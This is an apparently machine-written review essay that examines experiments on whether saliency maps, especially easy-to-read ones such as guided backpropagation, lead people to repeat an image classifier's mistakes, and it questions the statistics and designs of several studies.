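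They considered an explanation good if it led to fast and accurate decisions, an idea from Schmidt and Biessmann's earlier study of text. Their evidence about ease of use, however, comes from accuracy and how often people felt confident enough to choose an emotion. They also recorded reaction times, but discuss only how these changed as more pixels appeared, not whether any method made people faster.

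With 6% of the pixels visible, people chose an emotion in 663 of 1,860 cases and answered "I don't know" in the rest. With 60% visible, everyone chose an emotion and got it right. Between these extremes, guided backpropagation was the easiest attribution method to use. When the masks revealed 6% to 15% of the pixels, people chose an emotion almost twice as often with guided backpropagation as with the plain gradient. They were also most accurate with guided backpropagation, and slightly more accurate with LRP than with the gradient. These differences in accuracy were largest when around 15% of the pixels were visible.

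Biessmann and Refiano measured copying by counting how often people gave the same answer as the model when the model was wrong. With 6% to 19% of the pixels visible, these matches were most common for guided backpropagation.

They call this result a "trend" and present it in a graph, with no significance test, but then write that it "shows" that more intuitive explanations lead people to repeat wrong predictions. The experiment also used only ten faces. If the model did about as well on those as on the full set, it misclassified about four of them. Even with 62 participants, a single ambiguous face could produce the trend.

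Each person also saw every face in three series, one per method, and each series ended with most of the face visible. By the second or third series, some people may have recognised a face from very few pixels. The random order should have kept this from consistently favouring one method, but the repetition makes the differences between methods harder to interpret.

### People did not see the model's answer

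The screen that Biessmann and Refiano describe showed a masked photograph, a question and three buttons, but not the model's label. People therefore couldn't defer to the model's prediction, as they could in the experiments with dogs and everyday objects. The model could have influenced them only through which pixels were shown.

A saliency map could lead viewers to copy a model's mistake. If a model takes the bared teeth of an angry face for a smile, a mask that shows the teeth and hides the frown could lead a viewer to do the same, much as a red cross could make "ambulance" a reasonable label for a jeep. However, guided backpropagation seems unlikely to pass on a specific mistake, because it highlights nearly the same outlines whichever class the user asks about.

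The experiment also had only two emotions, so its data don't show whether a participant copied the model's mistake or made the same one independently. If the model called an angry face happy, anyone who got that face wrong also called it happy.

The experiment would have been more informative if it had used all seven expressions. Suppose the model had called an angry face disgusted. If people who got it wrong had also chosen "disgust" much more often than "sadness" or "fear", the match would have suggested that they were using the same misleading evidence as the model. Even then, the researchers would have needed a comparison with other masks, because anger may simply look more like disgust than like fear.

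Even with two emotions, the faces the model classified correctly would be a useful comparison. If guided backpropagation passed on the model's mistakes, people should have become less accurate on the faces the model got wrong and more accurate on those it got right. If it only made people readier to guess, wrong answers should have become more common on both. But Biessmann and Refiano report the overlap only for the model's errors, and their accuracy figures cover all faces together.

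The paper also doesn't specify which predictions counted as wrong. In a separate analysis, the researchers fed the masked photographs to EmoPy, and its answers changed with the mask. If they used these answers to calculate the overlap, the set of wrong predictions differed between methods, and guided backpropagation could have had a larger overlap just because its set included harder faces. Using EmoPy's answers to the full photographs would have avoided this problem.

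### How fewer "I don't know" answers can raise the overlap

The most serious problem is that people could answer "I don't know", which cannot match the model's wrong prediction. A map that encourages people to choose an emotion therefore gives them more chances to match the prediction, even if they become better at recognising emotions.

In a made-up example, the model is wrong in 100 cases. With a harder map, people choose an emotion in 40 of them and get 10 of those wrong. With an easier map, they choose an emotion in 80 and get 16 of those wrong.

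| | Harder map | Easier map |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 60 | 20 |
| Correct labels | 30 | 64 |
| Wrong labels, all matching the model | 10 | 16 |
| Overlap with the model, as a share of all cases | 10% | 16% |
| Accuracy, as a share of all cases | 30% | 64% |
| Wrong labels as a share of labels given | 25% | 20% |

The easier map produces more labels, higher accuracy and a larger overlap with the model's errors, the same pattern Biessmann and Refiano found. But when people choose a label, they are wrong less often than with the harder map. If the first 40 labels stayed the same, the easier map turned 40 abstentions into 34 correct answers and 6 wrong ones, which could happen without the model persuading anyone.

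More generally, let $a$ be the share of cases in which people give a label and $e$ the share of those labels that are wrong. When there are only two classes and the model is wrong, the overlap is

$$\text{overlap} = a \times e$$

If $a$ doubles, the overlap rises unless $e$ falls by more than half. In the example, the error rate with the easier map would have to fall from 25% to below 12.5% to keep the overlap from rising. Guided backpropagation produced nearly twice as many labels as the gradient when 6% to 15% of the pixels were visible. Its overlap with the model's errors was also larger in nearly the same range.

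If everyone had been forced to choose, the shares of correct and wrong answers on the faces that the model got wrong would have added up to 100%, so a larger overlap would have meant lower accuracy on those faces. Guided backpropagation could then have improved people's overall accuracy while making them copy more errors only if its benefits came from the faces that the model got right.

This argument holds only if Biessmann and Refiano included the "I don't know" answers when they calculated the overlap. If they left them out, the overlap in the example would fall from 25% to 20%, and the larger overlap they observed would need another explanation. Their accuracy figures suggest that they included them. Accuracy was as low as 20% with the smallest masks, although guessing between two emotions would give about 50%. People are unlikely to have done that much worse than chance, so the researchers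 probably counted "I don't know" as incorrect. They may also have counted it as not matching the model when they calculated the overlap, but they don't say how they treated it in either measure.

A later version of the paper doesn't settle the question. In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) describe the same experiment with 62 people and again use "I don't know" as a measure of uncertainty, but they don't explain how these answers entered the accuracy figures. They also leave out the overlap with the model's wrong predictions. This is a short workshop paper about a different question, so the omission doesn't mean they had withdrawn the finding, but the 2019 version is the only source for it.

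The extra wrong answers could still matter in practice. If "I don't know" sends a case to a colleague for a second look, 6 more mistakes get through with the easier map in the example. But this would happen because people became more willing to answer, and an employer could address it by changing when they have to ask for help. If people were instead adopting the model's mistakes, the employer would need a different remedy, such as changing what the map shows.

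Müller found that the choice of attribution method made the most difference when people had to classify photographs that were mostly masked, but notes that this bears little resemblance to how people use saliency maps in practice. Guided backpropagation may be easy to use in this experiment because its pixels preserve a recognisable face, which would help much less if people could see the whole face.

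### Good and bad maps for the same prediction

A better test keeps the photograph and the prediction the same and changes only the map. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, did this with 1,058 crowd workers who guessed people's ages from photographs of their faces. The model was off by an average of 5.24 years on its standard test set and 8.5 years on the experiment's photographs, which had a more even spread of ages, including more older faces.

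Some participants guessed without help and others saw only the model's guess. Three further groups saw the model's guess with one of these maps:

- The accurate map came from the same network as the guess. It used integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up the gradients as a blank image gradually turns into the photograph. It mostly highlighted the eyes, lines on the face, and the areas around the mouth and nose.
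- The misleading map came from a different network, which the researchers had trained on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age. It often highlighted both the face and the background.
- The random map ignored the photograph and highlighted a patch near the edge of the picture.

The three groups saw guesses from the same good network, so differences between the groups should come from the maps. Because age is a number, Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close, in years, a person's guess was to the model's, rather than by counting copied errors.

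The maps hardly changed how closely people followed the model's guesses. Compared with people who saw only the model's guess, people who also saw the accurate map gave answers 0.4 years closer to it, while those who saw either faulty map gave answers 0.5 years further away. Neither these differences nor those between the maps were statistically significant. The study had about 83 people and 828 guesses per group, so it could have missed a small effect. The 95% confidence interval for the accurate map runs from 1.1 years closer to 0.4 years further away.

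Chu and colleagues also divided the guesses by whether the model and the person were more or less accurate than average. The last two columns of the table cover photographs on which the model did worse than average. Distances are in years, compared with people who saw no map. A positive number means people moved away from the model's guess.

| Map | Rating out of 7 | All guesses | Model worse, person better than average | Both worse than average |
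|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.37 | −0.4 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Misleading | 5.05 | +0.5 | +0.7 | +1.0 |
| Random | 4.71 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.4 |

People stayed closer to the model's poor guesses with the maps that were rated higher, as the stronger claim predicts. But they were no closer to those guesses with the accurate map than with no map. The gap came from the faulty maps, which seem to have made people more sceptical. If this pattern is real, people stayed closer to bad guesses with the accurate map than with faulty ones only because the accurate map didn't make them doubt the model.

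The evidence for this pattern is weak, because none of the figures was significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Dividing people by their accuracy is also awkward, because it partly divides them by how much they followed the model. Someone who fully adopted a bad guess from the model would usually end up with a bad guess too. The two columns are best read together, and both put the maps in the same order.

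People followed the model's bad guesses even when they saw no map. On photographs for which the model did worse than average and the person did better, people who saw only the model's guess were 1.1 years less accurate than people who worked alone. The gap was also 1.1 years with the accurate map, 1.2 with the misleading one and 0.8 with the random one. Most of the harm therefore came from showing the guess, and even an obviously faulty map did little to prevent it.

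The participants' comments suggest one reason. One person who saw random maps wrote that the AI had recognised the face poorly, but that the ages sounded mostly right, so they went along with them. Others gave less weight to the guesses when the highlights were in the wrong place. People also don't seem to have studied the maps for long. They spent 5.9 seconds on each photograph with the accurate map and 5.2 seconds with only the model's guess.

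Müller suggests another reason, that people already know where to look when they judge someone's age. The hard part is estimating an age from features such as wrinkles, and a map doesn't help with that. A bad map may hurt performance more in a task where location matters more. Müller mentions a visual quality control experiment with simulated explanations, in which people performed worse with misplaced highlights than with no explanation.

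This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ease. The faulty maps were less faithful, because they did not come from the network that made the guess, and less plausible, because they highlighted walls and corners, but they were not necessarily harder to read. A red patch in an empty corner is very easy to read, and a viewer can quickly conclude that something is wrong. The ratings don't separate ease from plausibility either, since Chu and colleagues asked in a single item how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable. Even the random maps scored 4.71 out of 7, so the three maps may have differed too little in perceived ease to show its effect.

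### Maps that people find easier to interpret

A 2023 experiment by Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada came closer to supporting the stronger claim. People saw an image and an AI's answer, then accepted or rejected the answer. According to Müller, well-positioned, interpretable maps led them to agree with the AI whether or not it was right.

In signal detection terms, this looks like a change in response bias, not sensitivity. That could also explain why Müller lists the same paper among those in which map quality had little effect on performance. When people accept the model's answers more readily, the gains and losses can cancel out.

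This is better evidence for the stronger claim than the experiment with masked faces, because people saw the AI's answer and could accept it when it was wrong. It still leaves some doubt about the baseline, because Müller's table lists no effect for ordinary maps compared with no explanation. Well-positioned maps may have raised agreement only in comparison with badly positioned ones. The result would then support the claim that easier maps lead to more agreement than harder ones, but not that maps lead to more agreement than no map. Müller's summary gives no acceptance rates that would settle this.

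In another experiment, the same researchers studied interpretability more directly (Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023, *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention*). They first checked how interpretable their heatmaps were, then tested how the heatmaps affected trust in the AI and use of it. They analysed the results with structural equation modelling, which estimates several linked relationships at once, so they could separate the effect of showing any heatmap from the effect of how interpretable the heatmap was.

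In the harder task, showing people heatmaps lowered their trust, but making the heatmaps more interpretable raised it. A very interpretable map could therefore leave people more trusting than no map would, while a confusing one could leave them less trusting. Averaging over both kinds could show no effect on trust, even though interpretability mattered.

This helps explain how easy maps could increase copying even though maps in general appear not to. A study that compares maps with no maps may find no effect because it mixed clear maps with confusing ones. But an easy map may also produce more agreement than a confusing one only because the confusing map discourages people from agreeing.

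The result is about trust, though, and people can trust an AI more without copying more of its errors. Maehigashi and colleagues also found the effect of interpretability in the more difficult task, where people presumably had less knowledge of their own to check the AI's answer against. This fits the difference between ImageNet and dogs, since maps also had more influence on people judging unfamiliar breeds.

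*Caution to the Exemplars* (Leemann et al., 2023) provides some contrary evidence. In a review, Müller includes it among the studies in which people did about as well with good maps as with poor ones. Müller suggests that the effect of map quality was probably weak and that larger differences, such as how ambiguous the images were, obscured it. This is plausible, because if some photographs are obvious and others nearly impossible, the map can influence people only on those in between.

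However, Müller's conclusion that map quality had surprisingly little impact is mostly about performance, which can stay the same while copying increases. The review also counts several different things as quality. One study used people's own ratings of the maps, while others treated a map as poor if it highlighted areas people consider irrelevant. Neither is quite the same as how quickly and confidently a map lets people answer.

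### An easy method in one task may not be easy in another

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) suggests that which attribution method is easiest depends on the task. If so, researchers can't test whether easier maps lead to more copying by comparing methods in whichever task is convenient. The study tested Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation on 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology. Before the experiment, the researchers publicly registered their prediction that guided backpropagation would do best, reasoning that human vision favors edges over surfaces.

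Each participant saw only one type of map. In each of twelve rounds, they saw three photographs of one class, such as ostriches, with a saliency map for each. They then estimated what percentage of images of that class the network, ResNet-50, would classify correctly. Finally, they looked at six more photographs of the class, without maps, and predicted which of them the network would get right.

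Grad-CAM helped most. Its users' estimates of the network's accuracy were off by 18.1 percentage points on average, significantly less than the 20.3 for guided backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME. For the six individual photographs, Grad-CAM users made the wrong prediction 37% of the time, guided backpropagation users 39% and LIME users 40%. Only the difference between Grad-CAM and LIME was significant. All three groups did only a little better than the 50% error rate expected by chance.

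The people did not notice these differences. The three groups gave similar ratings for trust in the network, trust in the maps and satisfaction with the explanations. Average satisfaction was close to 4 out of 5 for every method, even though the users' predictions were not very good.

Mathematical measures gave a different ranking again. Kares and colleagues calculated seven of them, and guided backpropagation had the best score on four. One of these, Deletion, blacks out pixels in order of their importance on the map and records how quickly the network's confidence falls. A fast fall suggests the map is faithful, because the pixels it highlighted were ones the network needed. Another measures how much of the highlighting falls inside a box people drew around the object.

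Conciseness is the most relevant result for ease of use, because a map that highlights only a few areas might seem easier to understand. On one measure of conciseness, based on how widely the highlighting is spread, people using guided backpropagation made better estimates with more concise maps, but people using Grad-CAM made worse ones. These associations come from only twelve classes of object, which differ in many other ways, so they don't show that conciseness caused either result. They do suggest that a researcher can't create an "easy" condition by picking the maps with the best scores.

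Biessmann and Refiano also found that results from people differed from computed results. When they gave the masked faces to EmoPy instead of to people, no attribution method was clearly best, and the plain gradient sometimes gave the highest accuracy. The pixels that guided backpropagation selected were easier for people to interpret but not consistently more useful to the model, so the method's advantage with people can't simply have come from greater faithfulness.

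The two experiments' results for guided backpropagation are compatible. Biessmann and Refiano found that people recognised emotions most easily with it, but they did not test Grad-CAM, and Kares and colleagues found no significant difference between guided backpropagation and LIME. The way the maps were displayed may also have affected Kares and colleagues' results. The Grad-CAM maps lay over a clearly visible photograph, the LIME maps over a faint one, and the guided backpropagation maps had no photograph behind them. All participants could see the original photograph directly above the map, but those with guided backpropagation had to match the outlines to it themselves.

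The tasks also required different things of people. They may need only a few crisp outlines to recognise a smile, but to estimate how reliable a network is, they have to work out which parts of the photographs it uses. Because Kares and colleagues used an AI-focused task, their results can't show whether Grad-CAM, the most helpful map in that task, would also lead people to repeat more of a network's mistakes when they have to name what they see. To test whether easier maps lead to more copying, a study would have to measure both how easy the maps are to read and how many errors people copy in the same task.

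## Why a readable map can make a wrong answer convincing

A saliency map could make a wrong answer convincing in several ways, possibly at once. It may highlight a sensible part of the picture, look much the same for right and wrong labels, or draw attention away from contrary evidence. These explanations apply to saliency maps in general, so they do not by themselves explain why easier maps would lead people to repeat more of the model's mistakes. That could happen if, for example, people trust a map more because it is easy to read, or if some of the clearest maps contain little information about the model.

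### Highlighting the right object for the wrong answer

A heatmap shows only which parts of a picture affected a network's answer, so it can highlight the right object even when the network misidentifies it. Suppose a network is shown a photograph of a dump truck and answers "pickup" when asked what kind of truck it is. If the heatmap highlights the truck, a viewer may reason that the network relied on the truck and so must have recognised it.

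The example comes from Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*. They studied a network that answers questions about photographs, and displayed the weights it gave to different parts of the image. These weights come from the network itself, but the viewer sees the same kind of heatmap that a separate attribution method would produce.

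To measure how sensible a heatmap looked, Ray and colleagues compared it with a record of where people had looked to answer the same question. They call the rank correlation between the two maps, taken over the heatmap's 49 cells, relevance. It is 1 if both maps put the cells in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Average relevance was 0.32 when the network answered correctly and 0.31 when it answered wrongly, so the location of the highlighting gave viewers practically no information about whether the answer was right.

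People seemed to treat a relevant heatmap as a sign that the network would be right. Crowd workers saw a photograph, a question and a heatmap, and predicted whether the network would answer correctly, with a bonus for accuracy. They expected correct answers more often in sets of photographs where the heatmaps had higher relevance. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not vary the highlighting on the same photograph. The photographs with sensible heatmaps may also have looked easier.

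Comparison with workers who saw no heatmap gives more reason to doubt that the heatmaps misled people. The table shows the percentage of cases in which workers expected the network to be right. Sensitivity $d'$ and response bias $c$ are calculated from these percentages, and a negative $c$ here means that workers leaned towards expecting the network to be right.

| Display | Expected success, network right | Expected success, network wrong | Workers' accuracy | $d'$ | $c$ |
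|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 64.0% | 50.7% | 57.2% | 0.34 | −0.19 |
| Ordinary heatmap | 63.2% | 50.4% | 56.9% | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| Selected heatmap and error map | 59.5% | 39.6% | 60.0% | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Human-like heatmap and error map | 65.2% | 44.9% | 60.1% | 0.52 | −0.13 |

Workers wrongly expected the network to succeed in about half of the cases where it failed, and seeing the ordinary heatmap didn't change that. But they made these predictions without seeing the network's answer, and the group without heatmaps saw only the photograph and the question. People who also see the answer "pickup" next to a highlighted truck might react differently.

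Ray and colleagues proposed a second heatmap, the error map, to warn people about such cases. They trained an extra module that predicted whether the network would fail with about 70% accuracy, and used Grad-CAM to highlight the regions that led the module to predict failure. In the truck example, the error map also highlights the truck, which suggests the network may be processing the truck incorrectly. The error maps had an average relevance of 0.28 when the network was wrong and 0.21 when it was right, a much larger difference than for the ordinary heatmaps.

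Two groups saw error maps, each alongside a new kind of attention heatmap. For one group, the researchers searched the network's 48 sets of attention weights for the set whose relevance differed most clearly between right and wrong answers. These workers correctly predicted 60.4% of the network's failures, compared with 49.3% for workers without heatmaps, but they were less accurate when the network was right. Their overall accuracy rose by about 3 points, which is hard to reconcile with the 30% improvement in the paper's abstract.

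No group saw the new heatmaps without error maps, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped. A one-line warning from the module that predicts failure might have worked just as well.

The other group's heatmaps illustrate the difference between plausibility, which is how reasonable an explanation looks to a person, and faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model computed. Ray and colleagues had trained these heatmaps to resemble human attention. They scored much higher for relevance than the ordinary heatmaps, at 0.57 for right answers and 0.54 for wrong ones. The training made them look sensible even when the network failed, so viewers could miss an error whose only visible sign might have been a highlight in an odd place.

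A faithful map can also mislead. If the network based its label "pickup" on the truck, a map that highlights the truck is accurate, but the viewer errs by treating the highlight as evidence that the label is correct. Making maps more faithful would not by itself prevent this error.

### Maps for similar classes

The problem gets worse when two classes share the features that matter. If a network tells kit foxes from red foxes partly by their ears, a map for either label will highlight the ears. The viewer takes this as support for the label because the ears are distinctive. But the map doesn't show whether the network responded to the width of the ears, their pointed tips or something else, so it would look much the same if the network had confused the two species.

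Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, describe this as the difference between showing "where" and showing "what". They recruited 1,150 people online for experiments on three pairs of classes. In each of three rounds, participants saw five photographs with a network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones. Some also saw maps from one of six attribution methods with the first five photographs, but nobody saw maps during the tests, so a map couldn't give away the answer.

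The researchers then divided the accuracy of people who had seen maps by the accuracy of those who had not:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\text{people with maps predict the model's output})}{P(\text{people without maps predict the model's output})}$$

Here $K$ is the number of examples people have studied. In the last session on huskies and wolves, for example, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps were right 84.1% of the time and people without maps 62.9%, a ratio of 1.34. Averaged over the three sessions, the results for four kinds of map were:

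| Map | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaf | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Control map, unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

SmoothGrad averages the plain gradient over several noisy copies of the image. The control map highlights whatever is visually striking.

Maps helped with huskies and wolves because the network had learned to rely on the background, such as snow. A highlight on the snow shows this clearly because it is away from the animal. Some maps also helped with the leaves, which lay people found hard to tell apart, perhaps because they didn't know which parts to compare. For the foxes, none of the six methods did better than no map, and the differences between the groups were not significant. Colin and colleagues had chosen the foxes because the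 network often confused the two species, and half of the predictions people saw were wrong.

To test their explanation, the researchers compared the regions highlighted for the two classes, using a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. The more alike these regions were, the less the maps helped, and the fox maps all had high similarity scores. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that the similarity made the maps less helpful. The correlation is based on six methods and only three pairs of classes, which also differed in the network, the photographs and how much participants already knew. A stronger experiment would make the ears of the same two species gradually more alike and leave everything else unchanged.

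Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness with Deletion, which Kares and colleagues also used, and found no pattern in the scores that would explain why the fox maps were useless. If anything, the more faithful methods tended to be slightly less useful in the other two experiments.

*How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, by Shen and Huang (2020), covers a wider range of mistakes. Crowd workers saw a photograph with its correct label, were told that an algorithm had misidentified it, and tried to pick the algorithm's wrong label from five options. The other four were random ImageNet classes. Some workers also saw five maps of the photograph from three attribution methods.

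The maps made the workers worse at this. In the first experiment, accuracy was 81% without maps and 73% with them. That comparison is rough, because the two conditions used different photographs and most workers took part in both. In the second experiment, two separate sets of workers saw the same 200 photographs, and accuracy was 73% without maps and 63% with them.

Shen and Huang sorted the photographs by the apparent reason for the algorithm's mistake. In the second experiment, accuracy changed as follows:

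| Apparent reason for the mistake | Photographs | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two classes look alike | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| The algorithm relied on the background | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The algorithm chose another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| The algorithm relied on part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| The official label was probably wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |

Only the drops for similar classes and misleading backgrounds were significant, and both had also appeared in the first experiment. When four of the five options are random, a worker without maps can pick the one that most resembles the object. The maps may have caused the drop for similar classes by leading people to abandon this good strategy and search the highlighted details for clues that weren't there. This explanation is after the fact, and Shen and Huang did not test it. They offer other hypotheses,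 including that attribution methods work poorly on images that a classifier gets wrong.

The drop for misleading backgrounds is more surprising, because a saliency map can highlight a background. In one of Shen and Huang's examples, the algorithm labels a bathroom that has no curtain "shower curtain". The result may differ from the husky result because Colin and colleagues' participants saw the same bias repeatedly, while Shen and Huang's workers had to interpret a mistake from a single photograph. The drop was also measured on only 18 photographs.

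Both studies used AI-focused tasks, so neither measured how often people accept a wrong label. They show that maps can fail to reveal when a network confuses similar classes, which would leave people without a warning. This fits the dog-breed results, where some maps led people to accept more of the network's errors. But a missing warning doesn't explain why people would accept more errors than they do with no map. For that to happen, they must also treat the uninformative highlight as evidence for the label.

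### Evidence outside the highlighted area

A saliency map draws viewers to the highlighted areas first, and they may stop there, assuming that the rest of the picture matters less. If the evidence against the prediction lies elsewhere, they can miss it, because a map for one label gives them no reason to look there.

The usual evidence for this is a chess experiment, although it fits the claim less well than it first appears to. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, gave fifteen chess puzzles to forty fairly strong players. The players saw each puzzle either without a map or with one of three kinds of map, which highlighted the pieces that mattered for the move chosen by the chess program Stockfish.

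All three methods remove one piece at a time and record how the program's evaluation changes. One older method, by Iyer and colleagues, treats a piece as important if removing it lowers the expected value of the chosen move. It highlights the queen in almost any position, because nearly every move is worse without it. Another older method, by Greydanus and colleagues, measures changes in the value of the position or in the program's preferences among all moves, so it can highlight pieces that matter only for moves other than the chosen one.

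Puri and colleagues designed their own method, SARFA, to filter out both kinds of irrelevant piece. It first converts the expected values $Q$ of all moves into shares that add up to 1, then calculates how much the chosen move $\hat{a}$ loses when a piece disappears and position $s$ becomes $s'$:

$$\Delta p = P(s, \hat{a}) - P(s', \hat{a}), \qquad P(s, \hat{a}) = \frac{e^{Q(s, \hat{a})}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s, a)}}$$

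If losing the queen hurts all moves equally, the shares stay the same and $\Delta p$ is zero. The method also measures how much the removal reshuffles the other moves among themselves. It expresses this as a divergence $D_{KL}$, which is zero if their relative shares don't change, and combines the two quantities in a harmonic mean:

$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

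A piece gets a high score $S$ only if both $K$ and $\Delta p$ are high. For example, if $\Delta p$ is 0.6, $S$ is 0.72 when $K$ is 0.9 but 0.17 when $K$ is 0.1.

| Display | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 56.67% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.0 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 71.0 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% | 102.3 seconds |

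These figures suggest that the focused map helped a lot and the other two maps did serious harm. Müller attributes the harm to maps that highlighted too many or too few positions, and cites the experiment as evidence that people may miss important features that a map doesn't highlight.

The paper's text and table contradict each other on this point, though. According to the text, Iyer and colleagues' maps highlight few pieces and "therefore are marginally better than showing no saliency maps". In the table, players with those maps solved less than half as many puzzles as players without any. These sparse maps matter most for the claim about missed evidence. Puri and colleagues also report no significance test and don't say how many attempts each condition had.

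Even if the table is right, the experiment didn't record which pieces players overlooked. The players with sparse maps may have ignored an unmarked piece, or they may have wasted time trying to understand the marks, which would fit their slow answers. The study also didn't test whether players copy a program's mistakes. The maps explained the moves of a very strong program on puzzles with a known solution, so the harm presumably came from maps that explained good moves badly.

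Many saliency maps can't show when the absence of something matters. SARFA works by removing chess pieces, so it can't highlight an empty square, even though an open file (a column with no pawns) can decide a game. Similarly, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?* that saliency maps for object detectors typically highlight nothing for an object that the detector missed.

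In one experiment, 68 people learned about a vehicle detector from driving scenes with coloured boxes around its hits, misses and false alarms. Some also saw saliency maps. With or without the maps, people became better at predicting false alarms, but not at predicting which vehicles the detector would find or miss. The maps made no detectable difference to any measure of understanding. Someone using such maps to check a detector would have to search the unmarked parts of the scene for missed vehicles.

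A study by Alqaraawi and colleagues gives more direct evidence that maps change what people notice. Participants predicted whether a network would recognise cats and horses, and were also asked to list two or three features that the network was sensitive to. Features that a map could highlight, such as legs, ears or the animal's outline, made up 83.9% of the answers from people who saw maps and 54.6% from people who didn't. For the horse photographs, people who saw maps were less likely to mention the background or colour.

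These figures are shares of each person's answers, so a rise in one kind of feature lowers the other's share. But people had room for only two or three features, so the highlighted ones probably displaced some others. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that maps may lead people to give too little weight to general properties such as contrast or lighting, but say this is unclear from their data. Participants also had good reason to name highlighted features, since the question was about what influenced the network.

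Older research on visual cueing isolates the effect of attention better. In these experiments, a mark called a cue shows people where a target is likely to be. In *Target Cueing in Visual Search* (1999), Yeh, Wickens and Seagull had soldiers look for targets hidden in images of terrain. Cues helped the soldiers detect targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. In Müller's summary of several other cueing studies, highlights helped when the system was right, but when it was wrong, people missed real targets and reported ones that weren't there.

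Saliency maps probably have some of the same effect, but they aren't fully comparable to cues. A cue marks where a target may be, while a saliency map marks what influenced the model's label, which may be a patch of snow. Müller left studies of target detection out of the review because they compared people who had both the AI and its maps with people who had neither, so any effect could have come from the AI's predictions alone.

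### Whether an easy map feels true

Psychologists call the ease with which people take in information "processing fluency", and have found that it can affect whether a statement seems true. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance would predict, and the hard-to-read ones true about as often as chance would predict.

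A saliency map could work in a similar way. A viewer who instantly understands a crisp highlight on a familiar shape may mistake that ease for a sign that the label is right. But a map's legibility depends on the attribution method and the display, and a wrong label can have a legible map. Of the proposed causes, this one would most directly support the stronger claim, because it predicts that people will accept wrong labels more often with an easier map than with a harder one, even if both highlight the same area.

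For saliency maps, this is still conjecture. A direct test would keep the photograph, the label and the highlighted region the same and change only how easy the map is to read, for example through its contrast or sharpness. It would measure how easy people found the map to use and how often they accepted wrong predictions. Biessmann and Refiano compared attribution methods, and Chu and colleagues compared good and bad maps, but both comparisons also changed what the maps highlighted.

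Two results come somewhat closer to testing this idea, and neither supports it. Müller reports that people in a 2021 study by Yang and colleagues performed equally well whether the same information appeared as a heatmap or as blurring of the less relevant areas. But this finding concerns performance rather than agreement with the model's errors, and the two displays may have been equally easy to read. Alqaraawi and colleagues found that participants were about as confident in their predictions with maps as without. But the maps accompanied only the example photographs, so participants weren't looking at a map when they made their predictions.

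Simpler maps can also be more informative. Colin and colleagues estimated each map's complexity from how well a standard image format could compress it. For huskies and wolves, people learned most from the simplest maps, but the results for leaves were inconclusive. They point out that a very simple map may leave out part of what the network used, so there is some trade-off between an explanation's completeness and how much of it a person can take in. An easy-to-read map might also change how much effort people put into checking the answer, separately from whether the answer feels true.

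Confirmation bias could also make a wrong answer convincing. A viewer who leans towards "malamute" sees the dog's face highlighted, finds a feature that fits, and stops looking. Someone who leans towards "Eskimo dog" might find support for that label in the same highlight. The map is compatible with both labels, so it shouldn't make either viewer more certain.

The evidence for confirmation bias with saliency maps mainly concerns people who build AI systems. Müller describes a 2022 study by Balayn and colleagues in which AI experts sometimes stopped searching for further bugs once they had found an apparent problem in a few examples. People also tended to judge the highlighted features by whether the prediction was correct, assuming they were relevant if it was and irrelevant if it wasn't. These findings are about debugging and don't show that confirmation bias makes users accept wrong labels.

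An experiment could test this by asking people for their own answer, then showing them the model's prediction, and then the map. If confirmation bias were the main cause, the map should mostly strengthen the views of people who already agreed with the prediction. If the map itself were persuasive, it should also change the minds of people who had disagreed.

### Maps that look clear whatever the model has learned

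Some attribution methods produce clear maps because they reproduce the outlines in the photograph. A viewer who sees every contour of a dog's face in a map may conclude that the network recognised the face in detail. If an untrained network would produce the same contours, the map does not support that conclusion.

Guided backpropagation is the best-known case, and it matters here because people in Biessmann and Refiano's experiment found it easiest to use. Springenberg and colleagues introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). It differs from the plain gradient only in how it passes signals back through the network's ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero. The ordinary gradient passes back through every unit that had a positive input and stops at the others. Guided backpropagation adds the condition that the signal coming back must itself be positive:

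$$R_i^{l} = \mathbb{1}[f_i^{l} > 0] \cdot \mathbb{1}[R_i^{l+1} > 0] \cdot R_i^{l+1}$$

Here $f_i^l$ is the input to unit $i$ in layer $l$, $R_i^{l+1}$ is the signal that unit receives from the layer above, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose three units have inputs of 4, 5 and −1 and receive signals of 2, −3 and 1 from the layer above. The ordinary gradient passes on 2, −3 and 0, while guided backpropagation passes on 2, 0 and 0.

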